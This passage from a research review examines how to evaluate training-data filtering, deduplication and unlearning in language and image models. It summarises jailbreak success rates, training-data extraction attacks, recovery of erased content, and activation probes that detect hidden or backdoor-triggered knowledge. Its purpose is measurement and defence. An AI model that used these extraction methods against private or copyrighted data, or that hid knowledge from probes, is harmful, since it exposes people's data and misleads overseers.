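The two models are also not a matched pair, because the one with 10% 4chan posts trained on about a tenth more text, and no control model received the same amount of extra harmless text. Posts from 4chan are also more extreme than most of what a toxicity filter would remove from ordinary web pages. Steering at equal strength did more damage to the model trained on 4chan, so it is fairer to compare results at a similar prediction error. With weak steering, that model had a toxicity of 16.3 at an error of 2.65,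 while the other had a toxicity of 28.3 at an error of 2.72, even with medium steering. This is a large advantage for the model trained on 4chan, but on a second set of prompts the same two settings gave nearly equal toxicity, at 20.1 and 20.4.

Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan data and 46% of the time on the model trained without it, but chance could explain the gap. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. Anyone who can run the model without the added safeguards gets the more toxic version, so the case for keeping toxic data is much weaker for a developer who publishes the weights.

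Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting or keeping it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that deletion leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, for example about racist violence in history. They scored web text for safety on a scale from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite unsafe passages with explanations of why they were harmful. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child. They also turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, and marked unsafe passages with a tag that the finished model could be steered away from producing.

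A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a package of safety measures, including rewritten text and tags, produced harmful answers in 8.4% of attempts to obtain them, compared with 38.8% without the package. It also refused somewhat more harmless requests. The drop in harmful answers comes from the whole package, so it doesn't measure the effect of a filter.

### Refusing questions about a removed subject

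If training on less toxic text makes a model worse at handling toxicity, removing a dangerous subject from the training data might make a model worse at refusing questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. Refusals matter because a model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions. One of their filtered models gave a fluent answer that listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips.

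One study compared an unfiltered model of 1.8 billion parameters with models whose training data was filtered in three ways. Document filtering removed whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical. Token removal replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, while loss masking left them in place for the model to read. Neither of these two token-level methods trained the model to predict the medical tokens.

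Next, they fine-tuned all four models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. A language model judged which outputs were refusals. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

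Rathi and Radford think their result is compatible with the toxicity studies because the tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way because the words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones, so even a model trained on filtered data has seen them.

A further test supports this explanation. The filtered models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, and the gap narrowed in larger models. But the filtered models' activity was worse than the unfiltered model's at separating neurology from infectious disease, two fields the filter removed together. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it answer questions about one field and refuse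 those about the other.

The explanation doesn't account for the document-filtered model's refusals of ordinary requests. Perhaps enough medical words remained in other documents that they no longer stood out as new, but the model had learned too little medicine to recognise the subject in the usual way. The experiment's three seeds varied only the refusal training, so the results may also partly reflect differences between pre-training runs.

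### What to measure beside the target

Tests of retained capabilities should start with the subjects closest to the one being filtered. Rathi and Radford targeted medicine and used biology as the neighbouring subject. Their token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. A single average over all subjects could hide such a loss. Longpre and colleagues found that a toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.5 lowered scores by 4.2% on questions drawn from Wikipedia and 3.3% on biomedical questions, but by only 0.3% on common-sense questions.

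Effects on different groups of people also need separate tests. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers use on pre-training text and three tools that block outputs. The study ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and compared how often each one flagged sentences mentioning different groups.

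| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often. For the groups in the table, only the list of sexual words shows a large difference. But the Dolma classifier flagged 50.9% of the sentences that mentioned people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5% for men. The differences for the list of sexual words are a serious problem because the developers of C4 used that list to remove any document containing one of its words, whatever the context.

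The team calculated the percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how likely a filter is to flag an ordinary sentence about a group. Suppose that 1,000 sentences mention each of two groups. For one group, the list of sexual words flags 50 sentences and the list of slurs flags 50 others, so the first list's rate is 50%. For the other group, the list of sexual words flags ten sentences and no other filter flags any, so its rate is 100%, although it removed only a fifth as many. The most striking figure in the audit, a rate of 99.3% for this list on mentions of Central America, may be partly due to this method of calculation. To measure how much text about a group is lost, a developer would need to use all mentions of the group as the denominator.

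Two students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the filters may be more precise on ordinary text. The disagreements still show what a filter can remove by mistake. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

To learn whether such differences in the data carry over to the model, a tester has to give both models in a matched pair neutral prompts about people, such as occupations, and count how often each group appears in the pictures. If women appear in 30% of the unfiltered model's pictures and 20% of the filtered model's, the tester needs about 290 pictures from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester should choose the occupations and groups in advance, because two or three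 of every 50 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Dialects need a test based on text that their speakers wrote, because counting mentions of a group does not measure how well a model handles its language. Stranisci and colleagues did not measure dialects, but they cite research in which harm detectors misclassified slurs that queer writers had reclaimed, and performed worst on text by the communities they were supposed to protect. A filter with the same weakness would remove much of that writing from the training data. To find out whether this harmed the model, a tester can measure how well both models predict harmless text in the dialect. Let $L_g(M)$ be the average prediction error of model $M$ on that text and $L_0(M)$ its error on general text. The extra harm to the dialect is

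$$D_g = \left[L_g(M_f) - L_g(M_u)\right] - \left[L_0(M_f) - L_0(M_u)\right]$$

If filtering raises the error from 3.40 to 3.52 on the dialect and from 2.80 to 2.82 on general text (invented figures), then $D_g$ is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. People who know the dialect should select the test passages, because a toxicity classifier, if one were used to select them, might reject the same harmless writing that the filter removed.

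## Copied training images and text

A model can also do harm by copying training examples that are harmless in themselves. Researchers call this regurgitation, and it can infringe copyright or expose private photographs and messages. The usual pre-training mitigation is deduplication, which removes all but one copy of an image or passage. A filter for clocks would try to remove every picture of a clock, but deduplication leaves many different ones in the data. The tester therefore checks whether the model reproduces a particular picture of a clock, rather than whether it can draw a clock.

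### A search for copies among 50,000 images

OpenAI had noticed that its internal predecessors to DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images. To measure how often this happened, it had a trained model generate images from 50,000 training captions, apparently one per caption. A program ranked the images by their similarity to the caption's original training image, and people inspected the closest matches and found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%.

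Almost all the copies were simple vector graphics, which contain little information and are probably easy to memorise. Each copied image also had near-duplicates in the training set. For example, the set might contain drawings of the same clock at one o'clock, two o'clock, and so on. Removing only exact duplicates would leave these in place, so OpenAI decided to group images that looked alike and keep one from each group.

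Checking every image against every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. The company instead sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. If the clusters are similar in size, this takes about a thousandth of the comparisons, but it misses any pair split between two clusters. On a subset of the data, it found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Clustering a different random sample of the images moves the boundaries, and a search across five such clusterings found 97%. If each clustering had independently missed a random 15% of pairs, all five together would have missed fewer than one pair in 10,000. They missed 3%, so some pairs are probably hard to catch wherever the boundaries fall.

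Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would harm the model, because pictures of the same clock at different hours might help it learn to draw the time. To check, OpenAI trained two matched models, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated dataset. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained on deduplicated data.

The company then repeated its search with the deduplicated model and the 50,000 captions and found no copies. But a model can also copy an image that belongs to a different caption, especially if deduplication deleted the original caption's image and kept a near-duplicate. OpenAI therefore compared each of the 50,000 generated images with the whole training set and again found no copies.

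A fall from a few hundred copies to none is far too large to be chance, but the post does not say whether the few hundred came from the full-data model in the matched pair or from an earlier model. If they came from an earlier model, a difference in size or training time could account for part of the fall.

### What the search leaves out

Even if no copies are found, the rate on captions like these could be as high as 0.006%. That is low, but training sets are large. Drawing one picture for each of 300 million captions (an invented figure) could still produce 18,000 copies.

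The bound also does not cover someone who deliberately searches for copies. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion by prompting it with the captions of heavily duplicated training images. They generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in all. An automatic similarity measure identified 94 copies, and people who inspected the 1,000 most suspicious images found 13 more.

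Similarity measures also flag images that are not copies. When Carlini and colleagues compared pictures pixel by pixel on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies and green landscapes. Such false matches could push a real copy so far down a ranked list that people who inspect only the top would miss it.

Deduplication does not prevent all copying. Carlini and colleagues picked the 500 most unusual images in the training set of Imagen, Google's image model, and got the model to reproduce three, each of which occurred only once. The same method found no copies among 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training set, so the risk varies a lot between models. OpenAI may have used a random selection of captions, few of which would belong to images this unusual.

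More intensive searches have also found copies after deduplication. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, compares two models with the same design as version 2.1. The developers removed exact duplicates from both models' training data, and near-duplicates from only one model's. They then generated 500 images for each of the 350,000 most duplicated training examples. Different starting noise normally produces different images, so they treated an image as potentially memorised if at least ten of the 500 were almost the same. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of potentially memorised images to a fifth.

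On CIFAR-10 the benefit was smaller. Carlini and colleagues found 1,280 copied images in about a million samples from models trained on the original dataset, and 986 after deduplicating it and retraining. None of these results contradicts OpenAI's, since these tests sampled far more heavily and two of them started from the images most likely to be copied.

### Repeated text

For language models, the paired test dates back to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). The paper examined C4, the web collection used in the toxicity experiments. C4's makers had already removed some duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred more than 61,000 times.

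The team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed (about 3% of the total), and one with repeated strings of at least 50 tokens removed (about 7% of the text). They then drew 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token string found verbatim in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
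|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch, and by a factor of 6 to 9 after two. Each figure comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The deduplicated models copied more after the second epoch, perhaps because that epoch repeated every passage. If so, a developer who makes up for the removed text by training longer on the rest will lose some of the benefit.

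The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the original model. They did worse only on test passages that had duplicates in the original training data, where the original model could rely on memorization.

Samples generated without a prompt show what a model copies by accident. When Lee and colleagues prompted the original model with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, it reproduced the continuation, exactly or nearly so, over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data still copied more often when prompted with the openings of duplicated documents than with those of unique ones, which suggests that the deduplication was incomplete. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) retested the same models and confirmed that those trained on deduplicated data had memorised less. It also argues that any method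 fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates.

Exact matching can miss many near-copies. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), a tenth of the sequences that occur 32 times in the Pile also have more than 32 near-copies. This is a lower bound, because the researchers searched for near-copies only among sequences that were repeated.

### Text that models complete after its removal

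A model may reproduce a long passage word for word even if the passage was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing passages that a model had reproduced from the training data and training again.

They first trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. The team deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data. This new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Results were similar across four model sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

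Near-duplicates left in the data mostly explain this. The team searched the data for text resembling a few of these sequences, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the sequences come from templates. For instance, a genealogy site repeats the same questions, word for word, about the origin and coat of arms of one family after another. Deleting the passage about one family leaves the others in place, and the model can reproduce the deleted passage by changing the name.

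Stricter filters reduced this further. The strictest deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, and the retrained model completed only about 1% of the list. Much of what it still completed was easy to predict, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also deleted 31% of the training text, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the drop. Training a model with a random 31% of the text removed would show how much. The exact filter removed only 0.05% of the text, so dataset size hardly affects its result.

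Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-removal experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open language model. They replaced 1,000 memorised sequences with other text, but the retrained model still completed 74.4% of the removed sequences. The share may have been so high because software licences and other boilerplate were common among the memorised text.

Their results also point to a problem with how both teams chose the sequences. The original OLMo model, which was trained on all 1,000 sequences, completed the most at the checkpoint Bordt and Pawelczyk used to select them, and fewer at other points in training. A second model trained on the same unfiltered data would probably fail to complete some of them too. The 60% that Liu's retrained model no longer completed therefore overstates the effect of removing the text.

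Someone could also make a model reproduce a text while keeping that text out of the training data. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and produced up to 2,000 garbled versions of each by either replacing tokens with random ones or switching letters between upper and lower case. After brief fine-tuning on the garbled versions, many of the models could complete the original. Even a model with 500 million parameters completed one text word for word after training on versions with half the tokens replaced. A search of the fine-tuning data for long strings from the original would have found nothing.

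In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) dispute that verbatim output is unreliable evidence. They count a near-duplicate as part of the training data, because a model trained on it has been trained on the content. By that definition, many of the sequences that Liu's models still completed were never removed from the data. The two teams disagree less than this suggests, since Liu and colleagues also describe such sequences as members of the training set in all but the formal sense.

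Cooper and colleagues recommend testing the model on comparable text that it can't have been trained on. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a larger model in the same family, by giving it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could have occurred because the text was predictable. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 25-token completions in Liu's experiment fall between these lengths, so predictability may account for some of them.

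A prompt can also supply the text that the model appears to remember. Cooper and colleagues used a program to search for prompts that would make Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, produce a chosen sentence. The program found a prompt that produced a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which could not have been in the model's training data.

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word from an ordinary prompt, that is good evidence that its training data contained the passage or something very like it. It is weaker evidence that the data contained a particular copy. If a developer deletes an article at a publisher's request, quotations and reposts elsewhere in the data may still be enough for the model to reproduce it.

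### Counterfactual memorisation

A direct way to measure what a model owes to one example is to train with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of an example $x$ as the average performance on $x$ of models trained with it, minus that of models trained without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right]$$

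Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on it, and $M$ measures performance on $x$, such as the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly. Suppose that models trained with a private letter predict 90% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 35%. The letter's score is 0.55. A software licence might score only 0.03, with 95% and 92%, because models learn its wording from other copies. (These figures are invented.)

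To estimate such scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Articles about stock options that a website had produced from a template scored below 0.04, since leaving one out made little difference when similar articles remained in the training data.

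The paired tests of filters and deduplication have the same form. If $x$ stands for everything that a filter removes and $M$ for the unsafe rate, the difference is the effect of the filter. A single matched pair estimates this effect without averaging over training runs. For copied text, $x$ can stand for a passage and all its near-duplicates, which is closer to what a copyright holder wants to know. Most of the sequences that Liu's models still completed would probably score low on their own but higher when grouped with their near-duplicates.

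Training 400 large models would be far too expensive, but researchers can insert many test passages into one model's training data and compare it with a model trained without them. *Hubble* (2025) provides such pairs with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, so researchers can also compare the effects of the same insertions in smaller and larger datasets. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten experiments into one training run by changing 1.8% of the data. Experiments that share a run could affect one another, but they checked for this and found negligible interference.

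## Why a missing output does not prove missing content

A model that never produces some content may never have learned it, or it may have learned it and then been trained not to show it. Suppose two language models both reply "I don't know" when a user asks how a certain toxin works. One was trained on no text about the toxin, while the other was trained on hundreds of pages about it and then fine-tuned to decline. Their replies look the same, but different wording, repeated sampling or a little more fine-tuning may bring out the answer in the second model.

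The case for filtering depends on the difference between a model that never learned some content and one that learned it but doesn't output it. A developer who only wanted to keep that content out of ordinary outputs could fine-tune a finished model to refuse, which costs far less than training a new one.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call the two goals removal and suppression. They study machine unlearning, a family of methods meant to take content out of a model that has already learned it. Nobody can find a document among a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. The sure way to remove its influence is to train a new model without that document, but this is expensive, so most unlearning methods for language models adjust the finished model instead. These adjusted models are useful for studying hidden content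 because researchers know the original model had learned it.

### Many answers instead of one

Tests of unlearning usually ask each question once and use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. If the right answer's first token has a probability of 10% and a wrong answer's first token has a probability of 40%, greedy decoding will never show the right answer, but ordinary sampling would start it about one time in ten. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that once a sample begins with the sensitive token, the model often completes the rest with high confidence.

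Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers to the same question:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well answer $j$ matches the information that the model should have lost. If the score is simply yes or no, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ answers gives the information away. To estimate it, the tester draws $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the number $c$ that reveal the information:

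$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The leak@$k$ metric is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain at least one revealing answer. If 2 answers out of 200 reveal a fact, leak@1 is 1%, but leak@64 is 54%.

The team tested several unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all the authors and used each method to try to make it forget 20 of them. For comparison, they also used a model trained without those 20 authors. They sampled 200 answers to each question and used an automatic classifier to decide whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives leak@k as a percentage for some of the models.

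| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

NPO is a widely used method that trains a model away from the answers it should forget. When the test samples 128 answers per question instead of one, leakage from the NPO model rises from 20.6% to 74.5%. Leakage rises almost as steeply, to 62.2%, in the model that never learned about these authors, because 128 attempts are often enough to guess an answer such as an author's field of study. The researchers stress the rise in the NPO model, but the evidence of hidden knowledge is the gap between the two models, which grows from 3.7 points with one answer to 12.3 points with 128. As a share of the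 original model's lead over the model trained without the authors, the knowledge NPO left in place is about 31% when measured with one answer and 47% with 128. Testing only one answer per question would have made NPO look more effective than it is.

A model's guess can easily be mistaken for a memory. In one test based on a news story, models were asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. With greedy decoding, three unlearned models produced unrelated text, but each gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. A model trained without the news articles also gave the correct number in at least one of 64 samples.

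A model that has forgotten something should score about as well as one that never learned it, not far lower. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples from the model and trains it against whatever answers leak. After 128 answers, the resulting model scores 4.1%, compared with 62.2% for the model that never learned. Someone who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false test probably knows the answers, and a model that avoids the right answer this consistently may also have kept some trace of it. It may instead have stopped giving relevant answers to such questions.

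The sampling settings matter as much as the number of samples. One setting, top-p, limits the choice of each token to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. When $p$ is very low, a tester gets nearly the same answer each time. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with more samples when $p$ was 0.2, even if the other settings allowed a lot of variety.

### The probability of a given text

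If the question is whether a model can reproduce a particular passage, the tester can calculate the chance instead of waiting for the passage to appear. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a continuation $t_1, \dots, t_m$ after a prompt $c$ is the product

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) calculates how well different decoding methods recover training passages from two language models, Llama and OPT. With one attempt per passage, greedy decoding recovered more passages than any random sampling method. After about 3 to 20 attempts, random sampling recovered more in all but one of the combinations of method and dataset tested. With 30 attempts per passage, the usual measure of extraction understated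 leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

These crossover points are approximate. Tiwari and Suh counted a passage as leaked after 20 attempts if its probability per attempt was above 1 in 20, but a passage just above that threshold has only a 64% chance of appearing in 20 attempts. Some passages below the threshold would also appear, so the errors partly cancel out.

In one study, between 33% and 42% of passages were easier to extract with a shorter opening than with a longer one, although longer openings work better on average. A tester who tries only one length will therefore miss some passages.

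Calculating a passage's probability is especially useful when comparing a matched pair of models. For example, a removed passage might have a probability of one in a thousand under the unfiltered model and one in a billion under the filtered one (invented figures). Measuring the second figure by sampling would take too many samples to be practical, but calculating it takes a moment. The calculation requires access to the models' probabilities and covers only the wording the tester chose. A model could give that exact wording a tiny probability and still state the same fact in other words.

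### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for signs of knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a method from forensic psychology in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the test records its activations at the last token of each option. Let $x_{q,j}$ be the activations for option $j$ of question $q$, $c(q)$ the correct option, $k_q$ the number of options, and $\mathcal{K}$ a set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. The test first computes an average difference between right and wrong options:

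$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{K}}\left(x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j\neq c(q)} x_{q,j}\right)$$

For a new question, it picks the option whose activations extend furthest in the direction $w$.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families, including Gemma, Qwen and Llama, to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The test still identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models could not answer and 25% for random guessing. On a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, its accuracy was 85%, against a baseline of 30%. After unlearning, accuracy fell to about the level for questions the models could not answer. Dingeto concludes that the test can distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that has lost it, but accepts that further training might restore some of the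 lost knowledge.

A second 2026 study, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, is less favourable to unlearning. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues trained a small decoder for every layer of an unlearned model to turn that layer's activations into written answers. They trained each decoder on part of the material that the model was supposed to forget and tested it on the rest. On TOFU and two other collections, they recovered substantial information from models that appeared from their outputs to have forgotten it. For example, when asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the unlearned model answered 2004, while a decoder reading a layer just before the end produced the correct year, 2005.

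The two studies disagree about RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Dingeto's test found almost no recognition left after RMU, but the trained decoders found severe leakage. His test looks for one direction that separates right options from wrong ones, so it can miss information stored in another form. A trained decoder can find more forms of information, but if questions about the same author appear in both its training and test material, it might learn a fact during training and repeat it in the test. Running the same decoder on a model that never learned about the author would show how much of the score comes from facts the decoder learned in training and from lucky guesses.

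In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) give a model a question that names a subject and a paraphrase that leaves the name out, then subtract one set of activations from the other. This requires no answer options or trained decoder. The differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they scattered much less for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors. The average gap was 0.69 on one measure of scatter that runs from 0 to 1.

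The separation is very clear, but missing knowledge may not be its only cause. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions must cover at least five unrelated people. Activations for those questions might scatter more than activations for questions about one fictional world, even in a model that could answer them all. Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with Star Wars and again found a separation, but the unknown questions still came from TOFU.

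They also applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried several methods of recovering the knowledge. When they put examples in the prompt, more scatter was associated with less recovery, with a correlation of about −0.5. For other recovery methods, different measures predicted recovery best, and the relationship could be reversed. A developer could use the scatter as a warning sign, but it cannot replace trying to recover the knowledge.

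### Why decodable information may not be usable

Information can be present in a language model's activations without affecting what the model writes. The final layer turns activations into a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With only two tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 5 and 4. If the model encodes a fact in a way that raises all the scores equally, a decoder can read the fact from the activations, but the fact has no effect on the choice of the next token.

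In their 2026 work, Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $R$ the activations before the final layer, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. The function $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Under some assumptions about noise in the activations,

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

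The term $\mu_S$ is the part of the activations that varies with the fact, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out that part is, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. $\varepsilon$ describes how unevenly the final layer responds to $\mu_S$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the information about the fact in the output falls to zero, while the information in the activations stays the same. The theorem proves that this can happen, but not that any particular unlearning method works this way.

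A positive result from a decoder is therefore weak evidence of a capability. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, had lost much of their medical knowledge, but their activations still distinguished medical text from other text. To find out whether a model uses the information a decoder detects, researchers can change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. When Dingeto added the direction $w$ to the activations of a wrong option, one Gemma model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model evidently uses this information to some extent, though in most cases the change did not alter its answer.

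A negative result can also be wrong, because a developer can train a model to keep its activations from revealing the content. Dingeto does not claim that the test works on such a model. This matters less for a matched pair, because the developer has no reason to train either model to evade the test.

### The filtered model as a reference

All these tests require a comparison with a model that has never learned the content. Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal reference would be a model trained from scratch without it, but they consider this too expensive and use invented authors instead. A developer with a matched pair already has a filtered model that is close to this ideal. If an unlearning method works on the unfiltered model, the result should resemble the filtered model on every test, including leak@k and the activation tests. A lower score than the filtered model's would be a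 sign of avoidance, as with RULE.

To check whether the filtered model really lacks the removed content, the tester can compare its results on that content with its results on things it cannot have learned, such as invented people or events after its training data ends. As a hypothetical example, suppose that leak@64 on questions about the removed subject is 80% for the unfiltered model and 35% for the filtered model, and that the filtered model scores 33% on equally guessable questions about invented facts. The filtered model is then doing little better than guessing. If it scored 55% on the removed subject instead, it would probably have learned something from examples that the filter missed, or worked out the answers from related text.

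The main limit of filtering as a way to remove content is that a model can work out the removed content from the remaining data. Researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues keep the term in quotation marks because retraining removes only information that someone can identify in the dataset. Even if a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, the new model may still draw something that resembles him. An idea such as how to make a toxic molecule is even harder to delete, because it isn't contained in any particular set of documents and a model might assemble it from ordinary chemistry. The 16.6% floor in Friedrich and colleagues' image models is probably an example of this.

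Recovery experiments are also hard to interpret without a reference. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studied text-to-video models from which developers or users had tried to erase objects, celebrities or explicit content. The researchers kept the model's parameters fixed and adjusted only the numerical representation of one made-up word until the model produced videos like a set of reference clips. This brought back some of the erased content in all three models and with all three erasure methods they tested. In some videos the content returned only in later frames, so a judge that checked only the start would have missed it.

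Xie and colleagues argue that the recovered content must have been in the model, since they changed none of its parameters. But people also use their technique to make models depict new subjects, which suggests that a model can build a subject from parts it already has. Running the same procedure on a model trained without the subject would show how much of the recovery came from combining such parts. Xie and colleagues are more cautious about failed recovery, which they say does not prove complete removal.

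### Counting extra queries

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* measures how much harder filtering makes it to get a particular kind of image from a model. Child safety organisations have recommended removing pictures of children from training data that contains adult sexual content, so that an image model cannot combine the two. Testing this directly would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers tested whether models could draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless subject that also requires combining a child with something else.

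If a model draws the target in a share $r$ of its pictures, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is the smallest whole number $Q$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^Q \ge 0.95$$

The effect of the filter is the number of extra queries, $Q_f - Q_u$, where $Q_f$ belongs to the filtered model and $Q_u$ to the unfiltered one. If filtering lowers $r$ from 60% to 23%, a fall of 37 percentage points, $Q$ rises only from 4 to 12. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a user would need about 3,000 queries, which takes little more than eight hours at ten seconds each. A large difference in rates may therefore be a small obstacle to someone who can keep trying.

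The researchers trained a matched pair of models on each of two public collections, one with 2.3 million pictures and the other with 34.3 million. Both models in a pair had the same settings, starting parameters, data order and random noise. The filter combined an image model with a list of words for captions. It removed about 27% of each collection, including many pictures without children. The researchers estimate that it still missed at least 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection and about 519,000 in the larger one.

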